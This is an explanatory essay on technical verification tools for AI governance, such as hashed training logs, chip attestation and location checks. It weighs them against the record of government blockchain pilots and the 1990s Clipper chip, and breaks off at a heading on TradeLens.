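# Durable and fashionable verification tools in AI governance

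## What does it mean to verify a claim by technical means?

In AI governance, verification means checking a claim about an AI system with evidence that does not depend on trusting whoever made the claim. The claim might be that a company's chips are in Texas, that a model took a certain amount of computing power to train, or that the model now answering customers is the one an auditor examined. Some methods rely on people, such as the audits and legal protection for whistleblowers listed in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Technical verification adds software and hardware, such as hard-to-falsify records and chips that sign statements about themselves.

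A legislator drafting a rule for AI companies is likely to hear that the rule will largely enforce itself if every advanced chip must report its location, or if every developer must file a cryptographic proof of how it trained its model. Few legislators can judge the engineering, but they can ask whether the tool would check what the law regulates when the company under inspection has a reason to cheat, and whether anyone would still be running it in ten years.

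A verification tool is durable if it still meets a real need, against a real opponent, after the interest and funding that launched it have gone. It is fashionable if people choose it because the technology attracts attention, when a simpler method would work or the tool doesn't address the actual problem. Both words describe how well a tool suits a particular job, so the same cryptographic technique can be durable in one scheme and fashionable in another.

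Governments heard similar promises about blockchain ten years ago, and most of their projects ended as pilots. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide for the US standards agency NIST, lists fear of missing out as one reason projects adopt new technology they do not need. It advises organisations not to ask "how can we make our problem fit into the blockchain technology paradigm?" Eight tests, drawn from the record of blockchain and comparable schemes, help to tell a durable tool from a fashionable one before anyone pays for it.

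### Prover, verifier and claim

The party that makes a claim is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes these terms from a 1985 paper by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. In AI governance, the prover may be a private developer or a government, and the verifier may be a public body or another third party. The prover makes a declaration, the verifier tests it, and enforcement may follow. For large-scale computing, the 2025 paper proposes that the verifier check whether all of the prover's AI computing power went to permitted uses, so computing power that is unaccounted for matters as much as a forbidden use.

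Both sides usually have secrets. Developers fear losing their methods to competitors, and states fear exposing weaknesses in their military or industrial systems. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that the verifier may also have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover who sees the questions in advance can prepare a model to pass.

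The claim also has to be one that evidence can settle. "This model is safe" is not yet such a claim, because current methods of looking inside models are inadequate for showing an outsider how the models work, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The Board judges that other things can be checked now or soon: how much computing power a developer has and how the developer divides it, where the hardware is, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its safety protocols.

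### The building blocks

A hash function takes a file of nearly any size and computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The texts "1" and "2" have SHA-256 hashes that begin 6b86b273 and d4735e3a, with no visible resemblance. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file or find two files with the same hash. Yaga and colleagues estimate that finding such a pair would take about 2^128 attempts, or about 36 trillion years for the entire Bitcoin network at its 2015 speed. So a file that matches a hash published last year is the file that existed last year. The hash doesn't show who wrote the file or whether anything in it is true.

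Publishing a hash while keeping the file private is a simple form of what cryptographers call a commitment. If the file is easy to guess, an outsider can hash likely versions until one matches, so careful provers add a random number to the file before hashing it.

A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone can check it with a mathematically related public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the right person held the key or understood what they were signing. NIST (2026) describes attackers who steal keys or trick legitimate signers into approving malicious transactions, and cites the theft of $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 as a case of social engineering combined with a supply-chain attack.

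Signatures and hashes also depend on mathematics that may turn out weaker than expected. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. But a treaty or chip register may have to last for decades, so its designers need a way to replace its algorithms.

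An append-only log is a record in which people can add entries but can't change or remove them unnoticed. Each entry usually includes the hash of the one before it. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, which reveals the change. Yaga and colleagues trace the idea to a signed chain of documents from 1991, before Bitcoin. The keeper of the log could still change entry 40 and recompute everything after it, so the guarantee holds only if somebody outside has kept a recent hash. The log also can't reveal an event that nobody entered.

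A blockchain is an append-only log that several parties keep jointly, using a set procedure to agree on each new batch of entries, called a block. On a public, or permissionless, blockchain, anyone may add blocks, but they must spend or tie up resources to do so. An attacker who controls more than half of those resources can rewrite recent history, though this is very expensive on a large network. On a permissioned blockchain, an owner or a consortium decides who may add blocks.

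Permissioned blockchains are faster and cheaper than permissionless ones, and they fit more easily with laws that require known users. But they require users to trust whoever runs them. Yaga and colleagues note that the owner or consortium can legitimately replace any number of blocks, and NIST lists insider collusion as a notable risk on private networks with few members. If one ministry decides who may add blocks, everyone else has to trust that ministry, much as they would if it kept an ordinary database.

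Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it is running. In a typical design, the manufacturer seals a private key inside the chip, and the chip hashes its software as it loads. The verifier sends a random number, the chip signs it together with the hash, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old reply. A valid reply shows that a genuine chip loaded the software matching the hash, provided nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the hardware. Someone still has to read the code to find out what the software does.

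*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which a regulator periodically renews a signed certificate on the chip, and the chip slows down or stops if the certificate lapses. It also cites a description of remote hardware enforcement as "highly speculative" and "unproven". Experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to develop hardware mechanisms that rival states could rely on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

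A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that someone carried out a computation as stated, without revealing anything else about it. A developer could publish the hash of a private data set and then prove that a given program, run on the data with that hash, found nothing from a banned list. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the data, but the proof does not establish that the developer trained a model on that data set rather than another. Unlike attestation, which requires trust in a chip's manufacturer and physical condition, a zero-knowledge proof requires trust in the mathematics and in the software that implements it. NIST counts bugs in such proofs among the common problems of blockchain systems.

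### A hashed training log

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the long computation that produces a model from data by gradually adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. (FLOP per second instead measures a chip's speed.) *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses the standard estimate, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

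The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. This presumption brings extra safety and security duties. The developer must notify the authorities within two weeks, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, so the figure begins as the developer's own claim. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

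Suppose a developer keeps a log of a training run. The log lists the dates, the chips, 100 billion parameters, about 16.7 trillion tokens and a total of 10^25 FLOP. That total is the most training compute a model can use without triggering the EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk. On 1 March the developer publishes the hash of the log. In September a regulator asks for the log, hashes it and gets the same 64 characters. The regulator now knows that the log has not changed since 1 March, because changing even one digit would have produced a different hash.

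The regulator does not know whether the run used 10^25 FLOP. If the true total was 3 × 10^25 and the developer entered the lower figure in February, the hash would still match. The developer could reach the lower total with correct arithmetic by listing 16.7 trillion tokens instead of the 50 trillion the run had used.

The input problem is that a secure record can preserve a false statement just as well as a true one. Blockchain engineers call this the oracle problem, after the services, known as oracles, that feed outside data into the chain. Yaga and colleagues observe that a faulty sensor or an untruthful person can put bad data into any digital system, whether or not it uses a blockchain.

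Adding more cryptography to the log does little to show whether the developer's entries are true. A signature would tie the developer to the figure, which may help in court. A blockchain would establish when the figure was published and store copies of it on many computers. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the total follows from the entries without disclosing them, but the developer would still have supplied those entries. Attestation could do more, because chips might count their own operations and sign the count. A cheating developer would then have to defeat the hardware or do part of the training on chips that do not report.

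A plain hash is still useful because it commits the developer to one account before anyone knows what questions will follow. If that account is false, evidence from outside the log, such as an electricity bill, a cloud invoice or a former employee's testimony, may later contradict it.

### Why chips are the usual point of control

Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but a verifier can count chips because they are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. Few companies can make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, TSMC alone manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add in *How to Catch a GPU* that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

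Ownership is concentrated too. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The big sites are also easy to spot. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the Anthropic–Amazon campus at New Carlisle, whose computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. The group finds these sites through company announcements and studies them with satellite images and building permits.

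Counts of AI chips and data centres are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If developers learn to train dangerous models on less hardware, the data centres where they could do so will become harder to find.

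Finding a chip also reveals little about its use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) says that computing power has far more innocent uses than fissile material, which inspectors look for in nuclear arms control. The same processors can serve customers in the morning and train a new model at night.

### Four kinds of claim

Current proposals for technical verification deal with four kinds of claim, each of which runs into the input problem at a different point.

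- Where chips are. An exporter may have to show that its chips have not moved to a country under export controls. One method times a chip's signed replies to servers at known places, which limits how far away the chip can be.
- What a data centre computes. An operator may claim that its machines only serve existing models and train no new ones. Attestation bears on this, as do power meters and network monitors that a verifier attaches from outside.
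- How a model was trained. Here the claim concerns the amount of computation, the data or the method. The prover can keep a training transcript (data, code, settings and saved intermediate models) from which the verifier recomputes parts, or can try to supply a zero-knowledge proof.
- Which model is which. Weights are files, so a hash can identify them exactly, and signatures can record who made a model and from what. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that runs an engineer's training job and records hashes and signatures during the run, which lets a verifier later match the finished model to its declared data and settings.

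## What happened to government blockchain pilots?

From about 2016, governments tried using blockchain for land titles, university certificates, welfare vouchers, company filings and elections. Most of these projects never got past the pilot stage. Some became working services, and the most mature ones tend to use only a modest part of the technology, storing hashes of official records so that anyone can detect a later change.

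Researchers have counted government blockchain pilots far more often than they have measured their results, and several of the best-known studies count the same pilots.

### How many pilots became services

The fullest list of public-sector uses of blockchain in Europe comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Murano, Bruno and Vespri (2025), in *Blockchain barriers in public organizations*, analysed a version with 270 projects. About 172 (63.7%) were pilots, and 46 (17%) were listed as "implemented". Most of the remaining 50 or so were planned, under development or stopped.

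These percentages describe the list and may not hold for European government as a whole. According to Brizuela, Montino and colleagues (2024) in *Public Sector Tech Watch*, the Commission's team compiled a version with 183 blockchain projects by searching the news in several languages, reading academic and official publications, and inviting organisations to submit their own projects. The team left out any project with too little public information to classify, so countries that publish more look more active.

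Older versions of the list give a rough idea of progress. The European Commission's *European Landscape on the Use of Blockchain Technology by the Public Sector* (2022) contained 167 cases. *An overview of the expected public values arising from blockchain adoption*, by Rodriguez Müller, Martin Bosch and Tangi (2024), studied 165. *Global Adoption and Impact of Blockchain Technology in Government* (2026), a review in the journal *Information*, cites that article as finding that 54% of the 165 were pilots, 16% were in full operation and 10% had stopped. The share in operation has since risen only from 16% to 17%, while the list has grown by more than a hundred entries. But nobody followed a fixed group of pilots, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the early ones became services.

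Artificial intelligence is a useful comparison because Brizuela and colleagues collected AI projects in the same way. They found 940, with about 40% in operation and another 40% in pilots. They attributed the smaller number of blockchain projects to the technology being in its initial stages, although Bitcoin had been running for fifteen years by then. The comparison is imperfect because their list of AI projects includes ordinary chatbots and software that sorts incoming email.

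In *The uncertain promise of blockchain for government*, written for the OECD, Lindman, Berryhill and colleagues (2020) looked for projects that had gained users and compared them with projects that had not, to learn what made the difference. They had hundreds of pilots to choose from but found few successes. Few projects had moved beyond proofs of concept or small pilots, and the paper concluded that blockchain had had "minimal impact on the public sector so far". They call their evidence early and often anecdotal, and it is now six years old. Still, they were hardly hostile to blockchain, since they wrote the paper to help officials run better blockchain projects.

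Evidence was even scarcer in international development. Burg, Murphy and Pétraud searched the internet in 2018 for blockchain projects in the field and documented 43. They found many press releases and enthusiastic claims, including one of cost savings of up to 90%, but no evidence of results. They also contacted several blockchain firms, but none would share data. Many of the projects were new, so some may have worked later. But in 2018, a ministry deciding whether to buy such a system had almost no information except the sellers' claims.

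### Vouchers, land titles and company records

The Dutch city of Groningen ran one of the more successful projects. Its Stadjerspas gives residents on low incomes free or cheaper access to local activities. The city issued the scheme's vouchers on a blockchain and used smart contracts (programs stored on the chain) to apply the rules for spending them. Lindman and colleagues report that the city wanted more transparency, fewer intermediaries and lower costs. More than 20,000 people used the scheme.

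Groningen later moved the vouchers to an ordinary database. The scheme met a real need but did not require a blockchain. The city decided who was eligible and backed the vouchers, so residents and businesses had to trust the city under either system. A business that accepts a voucher wants to know that it is valid, which it can check against a city database, and that the city will pay, which no ledger can guarantee.

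Sweden's land registration authority, Lantmäteriet, began testing a blockchain in 2016 with the start-up ChromaWay, banks and other partners. A house sale involves a buyer, a seller, an estate agent, banks and the registry, and the project aimed to let all of them follow the sale in one shared record instead of passing documents back and forth. The partners demonstrated a sale in 2018, but Swedish law still required paper signatures to transfer property. Lindman and colleagues use the project as an example of how legal uncertainty holds such schemes back. The registry did not adopt the system for ordinary sales.

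Much of the delay in Sweden came from paper signatures and handovers between organisations. Parliament could allow electronic signatures, and the registry could run a shared database, without a blockchain. Swedes already trusted the registry to keep the record. Murano and colleagues cite a "trust paradox" in which blockchain has the most to offer where people distrust the land registry, but those people may also distrust the government's ability to run a blockchain.

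Georgia's land registry put a blockchain system for titles into use. It kept its existing database and added hashes of the titles to the Bitcoin blockchain, so that an official could not later change a title unnoticed. *Global Adoption and Impact* reports that copying a record to the blockchain takes about ten minutes, while registering land still takes up to four working days. The blockchain step adds a check but does not speed up registration. The review also reports that the expected savings remain largely unrealised and that Bitcoin's transaction fees can raise costs. The hash can't show that the registry entered the rightful owner in the first place.

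In the United States, several states announced blockchain programmes at about the same time:

- Delaware, where a large share of American companies are registered, launched its programme in 2016 to put company filings and share registers on a blockchain. A 2017 law allowed companies to keep their share registers this way. By early 2018 the state had slowed down, amid worries about disrupting its lucrative registration business.
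- Illinois started a set of pilots in 2016, including one that would give newborn children a digital identity based on their birth records. The state did not replace its ordinary system of birth registration.
- Vermont passed a law in 2016 that made blockchain records easier to use as evidence in court. The city of South Burlington tested the recording of property deeds in 2018, but Vermont's town and city clerks still keep the official land records.

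In each state, a filing, birth record or deed still had no legal force until a public office accepted it. If people worried that the office might later alter its records, the office could have kept a signed append-only log and regularly given outsiders the latest hash.

In 2022, Santa Cruz County in California announced a trial of a blockchain-based wallet with the company Humbl. Residents were to use it on their phones for county services and for documents such as permits. Without a blockchain, an inspector could check the county's digital signature to confirm that it issued a permit, and check a list on the county's website to see whether the permit had since been withdrawn. The announcement described what the wallet would do, so it isn't evidence of whether residents found it useful.

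### Voting with Voatz

Mistakes in a voucher scheme cost money, but mistakes in an election can decide who governs. Voters also can't prove how they voted without enabling bribery and threats.

In 2018 West Virginia let some voters abroad, including members of the armed forces, vote through a phone app made by Voatz. Their alternatives included slow post and insecure email. The app checked the voter's identity, partly by face recognition, and sent the vote to the company's servers, which were supposed to record it on a permissioned blockchain. About 144 people voted this way in that year's general election.

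Three researchers at MIT, Michael Specter, James Koppel and Daniel Weitzner, reverse-engineered the Voatz app and published their analysis in February 2020 as *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*. They found that an attacker who controlled either a voter's phone or the company's server could see, block or change the vote. They also found no sign that the app checked any record against a blockchain. Voatz replied that the researchers had used an old version of the app and had never connected to its real servers. But the security firm Trail of Bits, which examined the system with the company's cooperation, confirmed the weaknesses. West Virginia chose a different system for its 2020 primary.

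A blockchain could not have fixed the main weakness, because the attack happens before the vote reaches the blockchain. Malicious software on the phone changes the vote from one candidate to another, the server receives the changed vote, and the blockchain then protects it from further changes. Lindman and colleagues, whose paper also appeared in 2020, had listed Voatz as an example of blockchain lowering the cost of a service. Even if it did, a lower cost would not show whether the count was right.

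Other voting projects are smaller than they sound. Murano and colleagues found four working systems in this area on the European list, in Russia, Poland, Portugal and Estonia. These mainly handled surveys, opinion polls or exit polls, though the researchers note that the academic literature credits Estonia with building blockchain into its voting process.

### Estonia's timestamps

Supporters of government blockchain cite Estonia more often than any other country. Its system has lasted, but it is quite unlike what most people think of as a blockchain.

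In 2007 a wave of cyberattacks hit Estonian government, bank and media websites. Estonia already kept many of its public records only in digital form, so it had to worry that a foreign hacker or an administrator with full access could change a registry's data without leaving a trace. The state began testing a defence in 2008, before Bitcoin existed, under the name "hash-linked timestamping". The Estonian company Guardtime developed the system, called KSI, which the state has used in its registries since 2012.

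KSI works in five steps:

1. A registry computes the hash of a record, or of an entry in its access log, and sends only the hash to the timestamping service. The record itself stays where it is.
2. The service gathers all the hashes that arrive in the same second and combines them in pairs. It joins two hashes, computes the hash of the result, and repeats this with the new hashes until a single one is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.
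3. The service sends the registry a short proof, made up of the other hashes needed to get from the registry's own hash to the final one. For eight records the proof contains three hashes. For a million records it contains only twenty, because each step halves the number that remain.
4. The service adds each second's final hash to a running log and regularly publishes a summary hash of the log in newspapers.
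5. Years later, anyone with the record and its proof can redo the calculation and compare the result with the published hash.

Suppose an administrator changes a patient's blood type in 2020 and wants the record to look as if it dates from 2015. The changed record has a different hash, so the calculation no longer produces the value that the newspapers printed in 2015. To hide the change, the administrator would have to alter copies of those newspapers in libraries and archives.

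Lindman and colleagues describe KSI as a permissioned blockchain whose main benefit is that it stores the hashes of critical data in a form nobody can alter. Murano and colleagues explain that in the health system it protects the logs of who has looked at a patient's records, while the medical records themselves stay off the chain. A small number of known organisations can run such a service without a cryptocurrency or a contest among strangers over who adds the next entry. Its guarantee comes from putting hashes where the record-keeper can't change them, an idea that goes back to the document timestamping of 1991.

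If a doctor enters the wrong blood type, KSI will preserve the mistake. If someone deletes a record, KSI can't bring it back, so the registry still needs backups. KSI also helps only if someone runs the check and responds when it fails.

KSI's effect on public services is harder to determine. Murano and colleagues credit it with better traceability, less administrative work and greater public trust, in a health system that holds the records of more than 1.3 million people. But Estonians also have digital identity cards, a secure network linking government databases and online access to their own records, any of which might reduce paperwork or raise trust. The claim that KSI reveals changes to a record is better supported, because it follows from the mathematics of hashing and anyone can test it.

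Other lasting projects resemble Estonia's. UKAuthority's *Blockchain beneficial but not yet transformative for public services* summarises a set of European case studies in which the most mature services used blockchain for notarisation, recording that a document existed in a certain form at a certain time. The mature projects also tended to be simpler and more centrally governed. University certificates are a similar success. All seven working education projects in the European list issue or check credentials.

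### Benefits expected and benefits measured

The most optimistic figure in this literature comes from *How emerging technologies can solve critical issues in organizational operations* (Fosso Wamba, Wamba-Taguimdje and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the Commission's 167 European projects and concluded that blockchain improves several core functions of government. The paper reports a "97.1% coverage rate" for public services, but this is not the percentage of projects that improved a public service.

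The authors used a method called fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of characteristics that go together with an outcome. Each project *i* gets a score *x*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for how fully it has the characteristics, and a score *y*ᵢ for how fully it shows the outcome. Coverage is then

Σ min(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) / Σ *y*ᵢ

or, in words, the share of the outcome that occurs in projects with those characteristics. Suppose the data credit 80 out of 100 projects with better public services, and 78 of those 80 have the characteristics. Coverage is 78/80, or 97.5%. The result would be the same if all 80 projects were still on paper.

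Practically any project has the characteristics behind the 97.1%, which include a geographical extent, a responsible organisation, a function of government and a group of recipients. For recipients, the authors entered 1 for citizens, 2 for other parts of government and 3 for businesses, and they counted any score of 0.95 or more as full membership, so every project with recipients of any kind has that characteristic. When the best combination included a characteristic that many projects lack, such as working across different sectors, coverage fell to 17.3% for open government and 13.8% for administrative value.

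The data on benefits also have a weakness. Fosso Wamba and colleagues included every project, even those that governments had only planned or had already abandoned. Brizuela and colleagues, who describe the successor to this database, explain that most projects had not yet been formally evaluated, so the benefit scores rested mainly on the "projections and expectations" of the database team. Rodriguez Müller and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Joint Research Centre, refer only to "expected" values and call for research on whether they materialise. Since every project in the database used blockchain, the study could not compare them with similar projects that used an ordinary database.

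*Global Adoption and Impact* nevertheless presents these studies as a move from theoretical promise to documented outcomes. It treats an expectation that the database team recorded two publications earlier as evidence that the technology works.

The same review does contain some measurements. In one city's waste-collection pilot, operating costs fell by about 15% and fuel use by 12% over three months. But the project combined a blockchain with smart bins and AI route planning, and the review attributes the savings to the route planning. Dubai reported savings of about 5.5 billion dirhams ($1.5 billion) a year from making government paperless. Most of that would come from replacing paper with digital files, which a government can store in any secure system.

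The review concludes, more cautiously than its headline claims, that blockchain alone does not automatically make government more efficient, and that simple additions to existing systems mainly improve security and make records easier to audit. That matches the experience of Estonia and Georgia. Where tampering is a concern, better security may be reason enough for a registry to use the technique, even if it saves no money.

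Murano and colleagues found similar problems in the wider academic literature. Many studies measured whether people intended to use a system or were satisfied with it, instead of changes in its performance. Researchers also tended to write about proofs of concept in highly digital countries, where a project has the best chance of working.

### Why closures go missing

A new pilot gives several people a reason to publicize it. The minister can show that the government is innovative, the supplier can attract other customers, and journalists have a story. When the pilot ends, the supplier's contract may run out while the agency moves its staff to other work. Neither has much reason to announce the closure, and unannounced closures rarely reach newspapers or databases built from news reports.

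Suppose, for example, that governments announce 100 pilots, of which 15 become permanent services and 85 close. If only one closure in five leaves a public trace, a researcher will find 15 working services, 17 closures and 68 projects that still look like pilots. The researcher might conclude that the technology is young and most projects are still under way, when all 68 have ended. The actual European figures of 16% in operation, 10% stopped and 54% in pilots would fit this scenario, but they would also fit one in which many of the pilots really are continuing.

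The Commission's team tried to limit the problem by going back to older entries, but Brizuela and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the information to say whether pilots that had ended were still in use. Their observatory also gives an award to successful projects, and anyone who submits a project can be considered for it, but there is no award for reporting that a project has closed.

Reviews can repeat the same bias. *Global Adoption and Impact* describes trials in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain on the shipping platform TradeLens as signs of progress in the Gulf, although the platform's owners shut it down in early 2023.

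A list compiled from public sources can also undercount blockchain systems. Governments may keep quiet about those used in defence or policing, and an agency that timestamps its records may never call its system a blockchain. Closing a pilot can also be sensible if the agency learned that a cheaper tool would do. But other agencies benefit from that lesson only if somebody writes it down, and Lindman and colleagues' list of ten myths includes the belief that blockchain projects add to what people know about blockchain.

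### Two official projects since the boom

Governments are still pursuing blockchain projects. EU countries, Norway, Liechtenstein and the European Commission together set up the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure (EBSI), a network of computers across Europe. Its intended uses include checking diplomas, digital identities and official documents across borders. Brizuela and colleagues reported that, as of April 2024, the EU's latest digital work programme had set aside €10 million to develop it. They wrote that the partners had "explored" these uses, but did not report how many diplomas had been checked or citizens served. In May 2024 the Commission established EUROPEUM, a consortium of member states, to take over and expand the network. EBSI has therefore outlasted the blockchain boom, with public funding and a permanent organisation to run it, but this does not show that people rely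 on it.

EBSI has a better reason to use a blockchain than a single city or ministry does, because thirty partners share the record and no one country is the obvious keeper. A simpler alternative is for universities to sign their diplomas digitally, so that an employer abroad needs only a reliable list of universities and their public keys. The EU already handles electronic signatures in a similar way. Each country publishes a list of approved providers, and the Commission publishes a central list that points to the national ones. EBSI would have to work better than an extension of that system to justify its extra cost.

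On 28 August 2025 the US Commerce Department published a hash of its latest GDP report on nine public blockchains, including Bitcoin and Ethereum. On some of them it also published the headline figure, second-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.3%. Two companies, Chainlink and Pyth, helped make the data available to programs that run on blockchains, such as automated financial contracts.

Those programs may find the data useful. The step adds little protection against tampering, because thousands of news organisations and investors copy the GDP figure within minutes of its release. The department could also sign the file and put it on its website. The more serious worry that summer was political pressure on official statisticians before publication, which a hash made on the day of release can't reveal. Economists feared such pressure after President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau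 of Labor Statistics on 1 August, following a weak jobs report.

On 25 September the government revised its growth estimate from 3.3% to 3.8%, as it routinely does when more data arrive. The August hash still matches the August report, so anyone can confirm that the department once published 3.3%. An economist has to look at the surveys, tax data and methods to judge which figure is closer to the truth.

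## What happened to other attempts to enforce rules through technology?

Governments and companies tried to enforce rules through technology well before blockchain, and some of their schemes have run long enough to have a clear outcome. These include an encryption chip for telephones, a public log of website certificates, exhaust tests for cars and seals on nuclear material. A shipping ledger built by IBM and Maersk did use a blockchain, but it failed mainly for commercial reasons.

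### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority for a wiretap decrypt them. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described the scheme as voluntary and said the Attorney General would buy several thousand devices. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the encryption and kept the method secret.

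For the scheme to work, every encrypted call had to carry a key that the government could use. Callers with something to hide had a reason to leave the key out, so the chips checked each other:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts, one for NIST and one for the Treasury.
2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a new key for that call. The chip encrypted this call key with its own secret key and sent it along with the serial number and a short checksum.
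3. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if the test failed.
4. Police with a warrant could record all of this, read the serial number and ask the two agencies for their parts of the chip's key. With these they could recover the call key and listen.

The receiving chip did not have the sender's secret key, so it could not verify that the encrypted call key was real. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, which had just 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T who had experimented with a related device given to him by the NSA, showed that a user could try false data until some of it passed this check. The user would then have strong encryption that the government could not open.

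NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that Blaze's method did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers. By Blaze's own estimate, it took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a phone call. NIST added that government researchers had always known a determined user could defeat the access feature. It said such a user would more likely buy a different device or encrypt the call a second time. This was a reasonable defence of the engineering, but in making it NIST conceded that the criminals police most wanted to hear could easily avoid the chip.

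The public disliked the plan from the start. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of the 320 comments NIST received were positive, and that 80% of Americans in a March 1994 poll opposed the chip. Critics did not want the government to hold the keys and did not trust a secret algorithm. Twenty-six large computer companies also objected through their trade association. One of them was AT&T, which had agreed to put the chip in its own encrypted phone.

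Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T was the only company that ever sold a full product based on the scheme. The product, a phone device, cost more than $1,000. AT&T had planned to sell it with ordinary encryption, but the government persuaded the company to switch to the scheme and agreed to buy a large number of the devices.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow", but Blaze thinks the Clipper scheme would have failed without him. Software was making encryption almost free, while Clipper required people to buy special hardware. A growing store of everyone's keys would also have attracted thieves.

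The Clipper chip was defunct by 1996, according to EFF, a digital rights group that campaigned against it, but the policy continued in other forms. That year the administration proposed that private companies hold the keys, and offered to let firms export stronger encryption if they cooperated. In 1999 the government lifted nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved for *A Milestone in Encryption Control* and concluded that the industry's fear of losing foreign customers was the deciding factor. But one interviewee, a former technical director at the NSA, gave more weight to court rulings against the export rules, and another, the agency's former general counsel, said nobody had looked closely at the industry's claims about foreign markets.

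Police had warned that criminals would use encryption to hide their communications. Blaze cites the official count for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases and still got the evidence in all six. Encrypted messaging apps were not yet common, so those figures are weak evidence about police work today.

### Does chip tracking repeat Clipper?

Clipper came up again in 2025, when members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published that August, used Clipper to argue against any built-in control that could disable a chip remotely. The company said such a control would give hackers a single point to attack.

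The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that opposes the bill, extends the argument to location checks. An attacker who broke into the mechanism might learn where the military keeps its chips, or use it to get into the chips themselves. The group also objects that the bill tells officials to study ways of modifying smuggled chips, which could lead to a kill switch. And it expects some foreign customers to turn to Chinese suppliers, much as software companies in the 1990s expected their customers to turn to German or Swiss suppliers.

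The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users keep the government out. Both critics describe it incorrectly. The Center writes that it allowed unauthorised access through the government's back door, and Nvidia writes that it could let malicious parties tamper with the software. There was a real danger that someone would steal the stored keys, but Clipper sold too poorly for that danger to be tested.

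The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* lists three differences between location checks and Clipper. The checks could come in a software update, while Clipper needed new hardware. They would not read the data on the chip. Companies would run them openly and tell the government only about suspected smuggling, whereas Clipper relied on a secret algorithm. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who says that timing a chip's replies would not reveal its exact location. A control built into a chip need not resemble Clipper. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, puts Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects iPhones from unauthorised software, in the same broad category of on-chip controls.

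The supporters are right that a chip's rough location is much less sensitive than the content of a phone call. But if the chip's owner controls the software, as their third point says, so does a smuggler who owns the chip. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) describes a feature that Nvidia built as an optional software update. A smuggler could decline it as easily as a drug dealer could decline a Clipper phone, unless failing to answer a location check had consequences.

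The two cases differ most in the alternatives available. In 1993 anyone could get free encryption software such as Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), although it was hard to use. A company that rejects American AI chips has to find hardware of similar quality, which few other firms can make. The critics' argument about foreign customers will become stronger if Chinese chips catch up.

Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

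### TradeLens and the companies that stayed away

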